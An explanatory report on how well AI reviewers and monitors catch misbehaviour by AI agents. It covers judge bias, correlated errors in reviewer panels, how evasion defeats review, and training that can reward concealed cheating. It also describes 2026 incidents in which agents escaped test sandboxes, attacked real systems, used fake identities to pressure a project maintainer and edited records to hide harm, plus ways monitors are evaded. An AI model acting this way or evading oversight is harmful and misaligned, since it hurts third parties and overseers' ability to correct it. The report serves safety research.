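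Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDance*, used this kind of comparison on records of AI agents. Their system finds where an agent misbehaved in a real session, cuts the record just before that point, and asks other models what they would do next. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash score each response from 0 to 5. The researchers compared the scores on 3,945 test cases, each answered by nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus themselves.

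GPT-5.6 Sol scored other models' responses 0.38 points lower than the other two judges did, but its own only 0.16 points lower, a difference of 0.22 points in its own favor. For Opus, the same difference was −0.01, which is no clear sign of self-preference. Leaving out either judge's scores did not change that judge's own rank among the nine models.

This comparison assumes that the other judges are fair on average. If they scored GPT-5.6 Sol's style too low, GPT-5.6 Sol would appear to favour itself even if its own scores were right. If they and Opus both overrated Opus's style, the comparison would miss Opus's bias towards itself.

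Other recent tests found self-preference in every judge. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four AI judges scored complaint-handling conversations, and each favoured agents from its own model family most. Differences in quality alone can't easily explain this, because all four judges should then have favoured the same family. GPT-5 had the weakest preference for its own family.

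*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge in a test of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer did not remove this bias, and revealing the names reduced it by about 8%. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the bias. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family, although that result included their own answers.

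AI judges may favour their own output because it is familiar. *Who Judges Matters* cites research linking self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge, which would explain why hiding the author's name makes little difference. Using a reviewer from a different developer is a sensible precaution, but the same paper cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them.

### The arithmetic of three reviewers

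Using several reviewers might seem to solve many of these problems. If three reviewers each have recall r and make mistakes independently, the chance that at least two flag a real case is:

majority recall = 3r² − 2r³

If three reviewers each catch 80% of cases and make errors independently, a majority vote catches 89.6%. The vote also cuts a false-positive rate of 5% to 0.7%. Voting can therefore improve both recall and the false-positive rate, which adjusting one reviewer's threshold cannot do. If one record in 1,000 contains misuse, precision (the share of flagged records that contain misuse) rises from 1.6% with one reviewer to 11% with three.

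### Why shared errors shrink the gain

Real models often fail on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), decide how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The majority label from 100 people counted as the correct answer for each pair.

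All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

The nine judges are equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

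On these items, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. People disagreed about many of the items, so the models' errors may overlap less on clearer questions.

Other studies also found little or no gain from voting:

- In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel of small models was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best model alone.
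- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.
- In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), repeated runs of the same model had almost perfectly correlated errors, and a vote of three runs brought almost no benefit.

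The best models from different companies may still make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models.

### Votes, averages and challenges

The table below compares ways to combine three reviewers, each with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It assumes that one record in 1,000 contains misuse. In the columns for shared errors, all three give the same verdict on 39% of records and judge the rest independently. This is a simple way to produce a correlation of 0.39, though real errors may overlap differently.

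| When the system flags a record | Recall, independent | False-positive rate, independent | Precision, independent | Recall, shared errors | False-positive rate, shared errors | Precision, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 80% | 5% | 1.6% | 80% | 5% | 1.6% |
| Any of the three flags it | 99.2% | 14.3% | 0.7% | 91.7% | 10.7% | 0.9% |
| At least two flag it | 89.6% | 0.7% | 11% | 85.9% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
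| All three flag it | 51.2% | 0.01% | 80% | 62.4% | 2.0% | 3.1% |

Shared errors hurt most when all three reviewers must agree before a record is flagged. If their mistakes were independent, one in five unanimous flags would be wrong. With the shared errors in this example, 97% would be wrong, and the system would also miss more than a third of the misuse. If a missed case would be very serious and people have time to check the extra flags, it makes sense to flag a record when any one reviewer does.

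Averaging scores, as CAISI does, keeps information about how strongly each reviewer suspects misuse, but one extreme score can outweigh the other two.

The rule for combining judges' scores can change the results considerably. In Min and colleagues' system, a response normally passes if its average score is at least 4. On the test of whether agents made honest claims about their work, 71% of responses failed under averaging, 59% failed under a majority vote, and 79% failed when one judge's fail was enough. These figures don't show which rule was most accurate, because people did not label all the responses. Under every rule, agents did worst at making required checks before going ahead.

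A second reviewer can also challenge the first reviewer's verdict, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Transluce's study. A challenge requires the second reviewer to look for specific evidence against the verdict, which another vote does not. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) similarly argues for examining the reasoning behind answers when models share errors, instead of just counting the answers.

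But discussion among models doesn't reliably help. In *SLMJury*, no group of judges that debated did better than its strongest member did alone. A different kind of check may help more than another language model. For instance, the simple database rule in Im's study doesn't read the conversation, so a persuasive explanation from the agent couldn't change its result.

### What a panel does not fix

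Min and colleagues also compared their judges with people. Two people scored each of 84 responses, which gives 168 comparisons for each judge. The person failed the response in 140 of these and passed it in 28. In the table, a flag means that the judge failed the response:

| Reviewer | Bad responses flagged (of 140) | Good responses flagged (of 28) | Difference in rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 121 (86%) | 15 (54%) | 33 points |
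| Claude Opus 4.8 | 109 (78%) | 9 (32%) | 46 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90 (64%) | 8 (29%) | 36 points |
| Average of all three | 119 (85%) | 11 (39%) | 46 points |

The panel agreed with people most, with a kappa of 0.40 compared with 0.35 for Opus alone. But it flagged more of both the bad and the good responses than Opus did, as Opus might with a stricter threshold, and the gap between the two rates was the same. There were so few good responses that small differences between the judges could be due to chance.

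The panel passed 17 of the 28 responses that people had passed, or 60.7%. It passed 38 in total, so people agreed with only 44.7% of its passes. If a company used this panel to approve agents' work, a person would have rejected more than half of what it approved.

Averaging the three judges' scores didn't remove this leniency because all three shared it. People gave the responses an average of 1.68 out of 5, while the judges' averages ranged from 2.02 to 2.90. A company could raise the passing score, but the panel would then also reject more good work.

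Some of the disagreement came from the task itself. The two people agreed with each other on 81% of responses, the same rate at which the panel agreed with them, and their kappa was only 0.31. They complained most often that the rubrics had unclear boundaries between neighbouring scores, which adding a fourth judge would not fix.

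## What happens when someone tries to avoid detection?

Most test results so far come from records in which nobody was trying to hide anything. Someone who wants to avoid detection can learn what gets flagged before choosing what to do, so a reviewer's recall on accidental faults poorly predicts its recall on deliberate ones.

### Spam filters and the spammer's next move

Email filters ran into this problem more than twenty years ago. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam detection as a game with two players. The filter learns from old emails what spam looks like. The spammer, who knows how the filter works, then looks for the cheapest set of changes that would get a message through, and makes them if:

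cost of the changes < gain from getting through

The cost includes lost business, since a spammer won't rewrite an advertisement so thoroughly that it no longer sells anything.

One study tested a standard spam filter on 2,893 emails from a linguistics mailing list, of which 481 were spam. The filter missed 94 spam emails, a recall of 80%. When simulated spammers could make a limited number of changes to each message, the same filter missed all 481. It still wrongly flagged only two legitimate emails, so someone monitoring only false positives would not have noticed the failure.

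A second filter, built to expect the changes, missed 93 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones. This is close to a best case, because the filter knew which changes the spammers could make and how much effort each one took. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides continue adapting, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels as old tricks stopped working and then started working again.

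### Preparing for evasion can mean more false flags

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a milder version of the problem, in which people don't necessarily break any rule. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to choose its pupils. If parents found out, they could fill the attic with books nobody reads.

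In this model, the school publishes its rule, and parents respond if doing so costs less than a place is worth to them. The school should anticipate this when choosing its rule. For instance, if it wants children from homes with 100 books and any family can afford to buy 50 more, it should ask for 150.

Lowering a reviewer model's threshold can compensate for evasion in the same way, but it also flags more innocent people. In the invented set of 1,000 records, a threshold of 5 flagged 40 of the 50 misuse cases and 60 innocent records. If everyone who misuses the system lowers their score by two points, the threshold has to drop to 3 to catch the same 40 cases. The reviewer then flags 190 innocent records, because the scores of innocent people have not changed. Precision falls from 40% to 17%.

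Organisations often keep their criteria secret to avoid this. Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, since criteria leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their own approach beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimates of how hard gaming was for spammers were partly wrong.

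### How an average hides the concealed cases

Suppose that a reviewer catches 90% of accidental cases and 40% of concealed ones, and that a fifth of all cases are concealed. Its overall recall is:

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

An AI reviewer could catch 80% of cases overall, yet most of the cases it misses could be ones somebody tried to hide. This would happen if, out of 1,000 cases, it missed 80 of the 800 accidental ones and 120 of the 200 concealed ones. Concealed cases may also be the most serious. If each did ten times as much harm as an accidental one, the cases the reviewer caught would account for only 54% of the harm.

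The mix can change once people know about the reviewer:

| Share of cases that are concealed | Overall recall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 100% | 40% |

This also breaks the correction for counting misuse. Suppose that 1% of records contain misuse, the false-positive rate is 1%, and the share of misuse that is concealed rises from 20% to 60%. An analyst who still assumes a recall of 80% would estimate that misuse had fallen to 0.75% of records, although it hadn't changed. A drop in flags alone can't show whether misuse has fallen or people are hiding it better.

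### Where review can fail

Someone trying to avoid detection can take advantage of an incomplete record, spread the harm over many records, or add text to the record that is addressed to the reviewer.

No reviewer can flag an action that the record leaves out. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks in the summer of 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several flaws, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Testing the reviewer model on complete transcripts would not have revealed that flaw. If a tenth of all misuse never reaches the record, a reviewer that catches 80% of the rest catches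 only 72% of all misuse.

Harm that is spread out is hard to see even in a complete record. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with nearly the same title as Dalvi's, gives the example of fraudsters who learn that huge transactions attract attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. Each payment then looks ordinary. A better reviewer may not help if it still judges one payment at a time. Similarly, no reviewer in *The Oversight Gap* could do better than guessing when it read a single transcript.

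Only reviewers that read language can be misled by text addressed to them. The reviewer's instructions and the record are in the same prompt, so anyone who writes part of the record can include an excuse, a claim of permission or even an instruction. In Sun and colleagues' test, agents' false claims of success misled reviewers, and claims written to mislead them would probably do so more often.

### Training a model to pass review

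A model can learn to avoid detection without anyone planning it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. Developers may use a reviewer model to lower the score of attempts that involve cheating. But if the reviewer misses the cheating, the score isn't lowered, and training can make the model more likely to cheat in ways the reviewer misses.

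Suppose that the model can complete a hard task honestly in 30% of attempts and always completes it by cheating. As before, the reviewer catches 90% of open cases and 40% of concealed ones. An unflagged success scores 1 and a failure scores 0:

| What the model does | Average score if a flagged attempt gets 0 | Average score if a flagged attempt gets −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.30 | 0.30 |
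| Cheats openly | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Cheats and conceals it | 0.60 | 0.20 |

If a flag only cancels the score, training favours concealed cheating. A penalty of one point makes honest work the best option in this example, but not on a task the model can complete honestly only 10% of the time. Without the penalty, honest work would still score higher in this example if the reviewer caught more than 70% of concealed cheating.

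The numbers in this example are invented, and training can reinforce concealed cheating only if the model happens to try it in some attempts. Still, the example shows why a drop in flags during training is weak evidence that cheating has stopped.

Scoring the chain of thought carries an extra risk, because a model that loses points for writing that it plans to cheat may keep cheating and only stop writing about it. Developers would then lose the evidence that helped reviewers so much in METR's tests with GPT-5.

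### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI published initial guidelines for reinforcement learning in September 2026. They recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't push the model to evade monitoring of that reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend penalising models that try to exploit flaws in their test environments. That seems sensible, but it leaves some of the pressure in the table above, because a model is penalised only if someone notices the attempt.

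Keeping the reasoning away from graders has proved difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic, by its own account, exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, which scores the model during training. Anthropic reported this error in a risk update on Claude Mythos, but it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's attempts, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process then. The exposure doesn't prove that these models learned to hide anything, but it makes innocent-looking reasoning from them less reassuring.

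OpenAI has become less optimistic about monitoring chains of thought. Its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' limited control over their reasoning as reassuring, and its *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make models much harder to monitor. But in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol changed its reasoning when told to only 16.1% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so 60.9% of the time and sometimes revealed less when it knew about the monitoring, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

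The same tests included a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well behave better, but if the flags were based partly on its reasoning, some of the difference could be because that reasoning reveals less.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Improvements in basic training also let models solve more problems without writing any reasoning. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. They call their two measures imperfect proxies. A model's ability to control its reasoning is also not evidence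 that it uses that ability to deceive anyone.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour both during training and before release. Outside checks have only begun. Apollo Research, one of four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, has yet to report. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a plan for Apollo to assess whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable.

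### Evasion has costs and leaves traces

Hiding misuse usually takes effort and can defeat its purpose. When Dalvi and colleagues made their simulated spammers roughly preserve the meaning of each message, the standard filter caught 73 of the 481 messages instead of none. But the filter designed for altered messages did worse than before, missing 164 instead of 93, so restricting the spammer doesn't always help the defender. Effort is also a weaker barrier for AI agents, which can produce extra text with almost no effort. But they still can't avoid actions that are essential to the misuse, such as reading a file in order to steal it.

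An agent's actions can leave evidence in places it doesn't control, like the security alert in AISI's study. This evidence is useful because models don't always admit to cheating. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which nobody can edit later. A gap or mismatch between two such logs is a reason to investigate. However, write-once storage can't restore a record of an action that the software never logged, or correct a statement that was misleading from the start.

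Monitoring can also draw on the model's internal activity. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's monitoring, ahead of any reviewer model. These probes look for patterns in the numbers a model computes as it works, so they don't rely on what the model writes, although they can also make mistakes.

### Reading records together

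Reviewing several sessions together can restore context that a single record lacks. Suppose one user in 10,000 is spreading misuse over many sessions, and each of these sessions contains something mildly unusual that is twice as common among such users as among innocent ones. After one unusual session, the chance that the user is misusing the system is only 0.02%. If the sessions are independent, each one doubles the odds, so ten multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the chance to about 9%.

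That is enough to justify a closer look, but not an accusation. One person's sessions are also rarely independent. A security tester may do ten odd-looking things in a row because the job requires it, as Snowflake's trial showed. And the method works only if the organisation can tell that the ten sessions belong to the same user.

### Why random audits are hard to plan around

People can study a reviewer's criteria, but they can't study a random draw that hasn't happened yet. If human auditors read a random 2% of records and recognise 70% of the misuse they read, someone who breaks the rules once has a 1.4% chance of being caught. Someone who does it in 100 records has a 76% chance:

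1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.70)¹⁰⁰ = 76%

Audits can also deter people from trying. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, give the example of a loan applicant who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2. An applicant caught misreporting ends up 2 units worse off than one whose loan is approved. The full price of misreporting is therefore:

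0.2 + 2 × chance of detection

With a 5% chance of detection, the burden of misreporting is 0.3, so the applicant misreports. With a 40% chance, it rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead. The two options are equally burdensome when the chance is 20%. Checking more often than that wouldn't deter this applicant any further, but would expose more honest applicants to false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that the best level of auditing is the lowest that deters gaming.

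The applicant cares only about the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if caught, so a lender could get the same deterrence from rare checks and harsh penalties. A lender that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations would prefer this, while a planner who counts that harm would prefer more checks and milder penalties.

The model assumes that applicants know the chance of detection and weigh it rationally. An AI agent may not respond to a threatened penalty that way, so finding what the reviewer missed is a safer reason to audit agents than deterrence. If the harm may be spread over many records, the auditors should pick users or projects at random and read each one's records together, since a human reading one innocent-looking record has no more information than the AI did.

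## What has AI review caught and missed in real use?

In 2026, several organisations described searching real records of their AI agents' work. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) covers OpenAI's checks on agents used by its own staff. Anthropic has reported two searches of its test records, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that attacked real people during a test. AI review was very useful once somebody knew there was a problem, but only OpenAI's reviewer routinely flagged problems on its own.

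| Records | First sign of trouble | Who or what read them | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal coding sessions, five months to March 2026 | The reviewer's own alerts and employees' reports | GPT-5.4 Thinking, then people | About 1,000 moderate alerts, none at the highest level |
| 141,006 of Anthropic's hacking tests, July 2026 | A disclosure by OpenAI about its own models | An "agentic search" | Six affected runs in three incidents |
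| 481 million Anthropic transcripts, by September 2026 | Transcripts the July search had missed | A filter, then Claude | The same three incidents and a fourth already found in August |
| 122 of AISI's hacking tests, July 2026 | Unusual network traffic | Automated scanning and experts | 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs |

Like Snowflake's count of 610 flags, these are the organisations' own accounts. None of them gives the reviewer's recall.

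### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI's internal coding agents can access some company systems, read the code behind the company's safeguards, and sometimes try to change those safeguards. The company's AI reviewer reads each session, including the agent's chain of thought, within 30 minutes of its end and classifies suspicious behaviour by category and severity. People then investigate the more serious cases.

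In tens of millions of sessions, no real conversation reached the highest severity, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff. If there were 20 million sessions, the false-positive rate at that level would be only 0.005%, or one in 20,000, even if every alert had been wrong. But the low number of alerts doesn't show whether the reviewer is accurate or just lenient.

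The zero at the highest level also doesn't rule out real scheming. If three sessions had involved it and the reviewer had a 50% chance of catching each one, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance of missing all three.

Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the system, mostly in unusual or local setups. With 20 million sessions, the reviewer could have missed up to 20,000, which is 20 times the number of moderate alerts. These sessions may be less safe than the rest, because an agent with an unusual setup may also have unusual access.

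The clearest benefit came from individual cases. After one agent got an "Access is denied" error, it tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked wrong, and eventually switched to a permitted approach. A reviewer that read one command at a time might have missed this. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less common but did not stop, which is a worthwhile improvement whatever share of incidents the reviewer catches.

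### Why agreement with employees is not recall

According to IT Brief UK, the reviewer also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This result covers only the cases that employees noticed and decided to report, so it doesn't show that the reviewer caught every case.

Suppose there are 100 real cases, 40 obvious and 60 subtle. The reviewer flags all the obvious ones and 15 of the subtle ones, so its recall is 55%. Employees report ten cases, all of them obvious. The reviewer flagged all ten, but it missed 45 of the 100 real cases.

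Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have missed, called capture–recapture, which compares two separate catches. Applied here, it would be:

estimated real cases = cases employees reported × real cases the reviewer flagged / cases found by both

In the example, that gives 10 × 55 / 10, or 55, which would suggest that the reviewer missed nothing. The method goes wrong because it assumes that employees and the reviewer catch cases independently, when obvious cases are easier for both to notice.

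The number of reports matters too. Even if employees had reported a random sample of all cases, catching ten out of ten would be compatible with a recall as low as 74% (at 95% confidence). Catching a hundred out of a hundred would raise that lower limit to 97%.

OpenAI's deliberate tests could be better evidence because the company knows what it planted, but calculating recall requires the number of tests that caused no alerts as well as the number of alerts. The reviewer got a perfect score on a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code. OpenAI says this test is easier than real work in several respects, and that the company cannot yet confidently measure how much the reviewer misses in real traffic.

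The clean record from ordinary coding sessions also can't be extended to agents doing other kinds of work. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a hacking test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

### Anthropic's unread transcripts

That disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests, starting on 23 July. By the next day, it had found the three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The tests should have had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

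The transcripts already existed, and the earliest of these runs dated from April. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic discovered the attack only when it searched its records. Two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed anything either, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it published its account.

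Keeping the transcripts therefore made it possible to investigate the attacks but did not stop them. Anthropic acknowledges real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both it and the company that built the tests could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Anthropic calls the July method an "agentic search". AI agents presumably did much of the work, but their share is unclear because the company doesn't say how many of the 141,006 transcripts a model read in full. People could not realistically have read them all, since one person spending half an hour on each would need about 40 years of full-time work, and the transcript of one of the attacks contains more than 2,000 actions. Finding three incidents in a day is still good evidence that automated search is useful.

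The search still missed a fourth incident, from January. In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found another set of tests that had had internet access. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's computer. The model had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but another configuration mistake prevented it from stopping.

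The July search had therefore found six of the seven affected runs now known. It missed the seventh because it never covered the set of transcripts containing that run, so the miss is weak evidence about whether an AI reviewer would have recognised the attack. Testing the reviewer on records chosen in advance would not have revealed this gap in the search.

### Searching 481 million records

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

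This is somewhat reassuring, because the search covered far more records than people could read and found all four known incidents. But even if those four were typical of all serious incidents, finding all of them would be compatible with a recall as low as 47%. Anthropic also knew about them before it began the wider search, so it could design the search to catch similar attacks. The first scan would have missed any attack that left no sign of internet access in the transcript, and Claude would never have read that transcript.

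The first scan also limited the number of false flags. If Claude wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 innocent transcripts, it would produce about 9,200 false flags from the 9.2 million, compared with 481,000 from the full set. Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts Claude flagged.

A separate failure at Anthropic shows how a gap in coverage can look like good behaviour. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the automatic filters meant to catch requests related to biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Claude and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

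A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so nobody could later find suspicious exchanges without going back to the raw transcripts. This is not evidence that any contractor misused Claude. But a filter produces no flags either when it is switched off or when it has checked everything and found no misuse. An organisation that counts only flags can't tell which happened, so it should also count how many records the filter has checked.

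### Would Anthropic's monitors have caught the attacks?

After finding the incidents, Anthropic ran several of its existing monitors on the transcripts of the first three. One was the auto-mode classifier in its programming tool, Claude Code. This classifier can block an agent's action before it happens. Another was an offline monitor that uses Claude Opus 4.8 with a second filter to read records afterwards.

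| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that auto mode would block | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Actions flagged by the offline monitor | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged only where the model described the harm |
| The same monitor without the chain of thought | About 50% | Not reported | Not reported |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the incidents. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the model's actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half the actions.

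In METR's tests with GPT-5, seeing the chain of thought made reviewers much better at catching secret tasks, but Mythos 5's reasoning contained a false excuse. A sensible response would be to review each record both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either review flags it, although this would also add false flags.

In the third case, the offline monitor caught the internal research model only because the model noticed that it had harmed a real system and wrote about it. The rest of the transcript contained little evidence of the harm, so the monitor would probably have missed it if the model had not noticed.

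Auto mode did badly on this case too, perhaps because it had instructions not to block legitimate hacking exercises and the attack looked like one. The instruction is reasonable, since a reviewer without it would block much of the work it was supposed to supervise. Snowflake had the same difficulty with authorised security work.

Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which stop the public from using Claude for hacking, would have blocked all three attacks. This is weak evidence that they can distinguish an attack from the exercise around it, because they would have blocked the whole exercise. They reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, and they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, many of them before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in hacking tests because they flag so much.

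Anthropic's new blocking monitors also caught the attacks reliably. Anthropic built them after the incidents to detect this kind of behaviour, so the result shows that they can recognise a known failure. They could miss a larger share of attacks of a new kind.

### AISI's alarm came from the network

AISI's first warning came from network traffic rather than a transcript. On the morning of 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began checking the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop software. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

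The unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do. It had general network monitoring but no system built to watch these tests as they ran.

The alert was partly luck, because the agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. An agent using an ordinary connection to GitHub might have gone unnoticed for longer.

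AISI then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading. It found that Mythos 5 had taken 17 unsanctioned actions across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two in one of its 35. AISI does not separate what the software found from what the experts found, so the result is stronger evidence for combining the two than for AI review alone.

Some evidence also made sense only when several records were read together. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. Someone reading only a later transcript would see an agent find a useful account but might not realise that another agent had created it.

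When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity on GitHub to make it look harmless. Anyone who looked only at the GitHub page afterwards could have been misled, but the agent's transcripts still contained the original actions.

AI review did not help prevent harm. The agent created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting its code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were careful.

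AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By October, it had added real-time monitoring, tightened control of internet access, and resumed most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports Anthropic's view that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That is plausible for the new blocking monitors. But the offline monitor failed on the other Mythos 5 attack, which is a reason to test the claim on the actual transcripts before accepting it.

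### Finding an attack is easier than explaining it

Reviewers who find a bad action still have to work out why it happened. In July, Anthropic said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation, as Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning. In September, though the transcripts had not changed, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

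The new explanation came partly from experiments. Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, changed some of the evidence they saw and checked whether they behaved differently. For Opus 4.7, the results were:

| Change to the record | Reruns in which the model acted on the real company's systems |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Added evidence that the company was real | 67% |
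| Added a banner prohibiting access | 23% |
| Added a stronger prohibition to the user's instructions | 0% |

These figures include harmless actions such as reading public pages. Opus 4.7 already knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, so evidence about whether it had permission changed its behaviour much more than evidence about whether the company was real. Someone reading the original transcript could come up with this explanation, but the reruns are much better evidence for it.

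By contrast, making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour until the evidence became unambiguous. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls without the earlier reasoning, those copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. The earlier reasoning seems to have distorted how the model interpreted new evidence, just as it later misled the offline monitor.

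On 23 October, AISI published its own investigation of the GitHub attack. It gave Mythos 5 a summary of the work so far, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express, the model's attack rate did not fall. When researchers asked whether going ahead would cause harm, Mythos 5 sometimes agreed that it would and then attacked anyway.

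Anthropic released a separate analysis the same day. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of reruns from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Mythos 5's behaviour at that point is therefore unlikely to have been a freak accident, but the reruns don't show how often the model would get into the same situation in ordinary use.

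Reviewers can rerun a model from an earlier point with a clearer instruction and see what happens, which they can't do with a person. This works only while the organisation still has access to the model and a sufficiently complete record of the model's inputs.

### What published incidents leave out

An organisation can disclose only the incidents it knows about, so better review can make its record look worse. Suppose one company has 20 serious incidents and finds 80% of them, while another has 50 and finds 20%. If both publish everything they find, the first reports 16 incidents and the second reports 10, so the first looks more dangerous even though it had fewer incidents.

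Companies may also choose what to publish and when. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, and that Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October. The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

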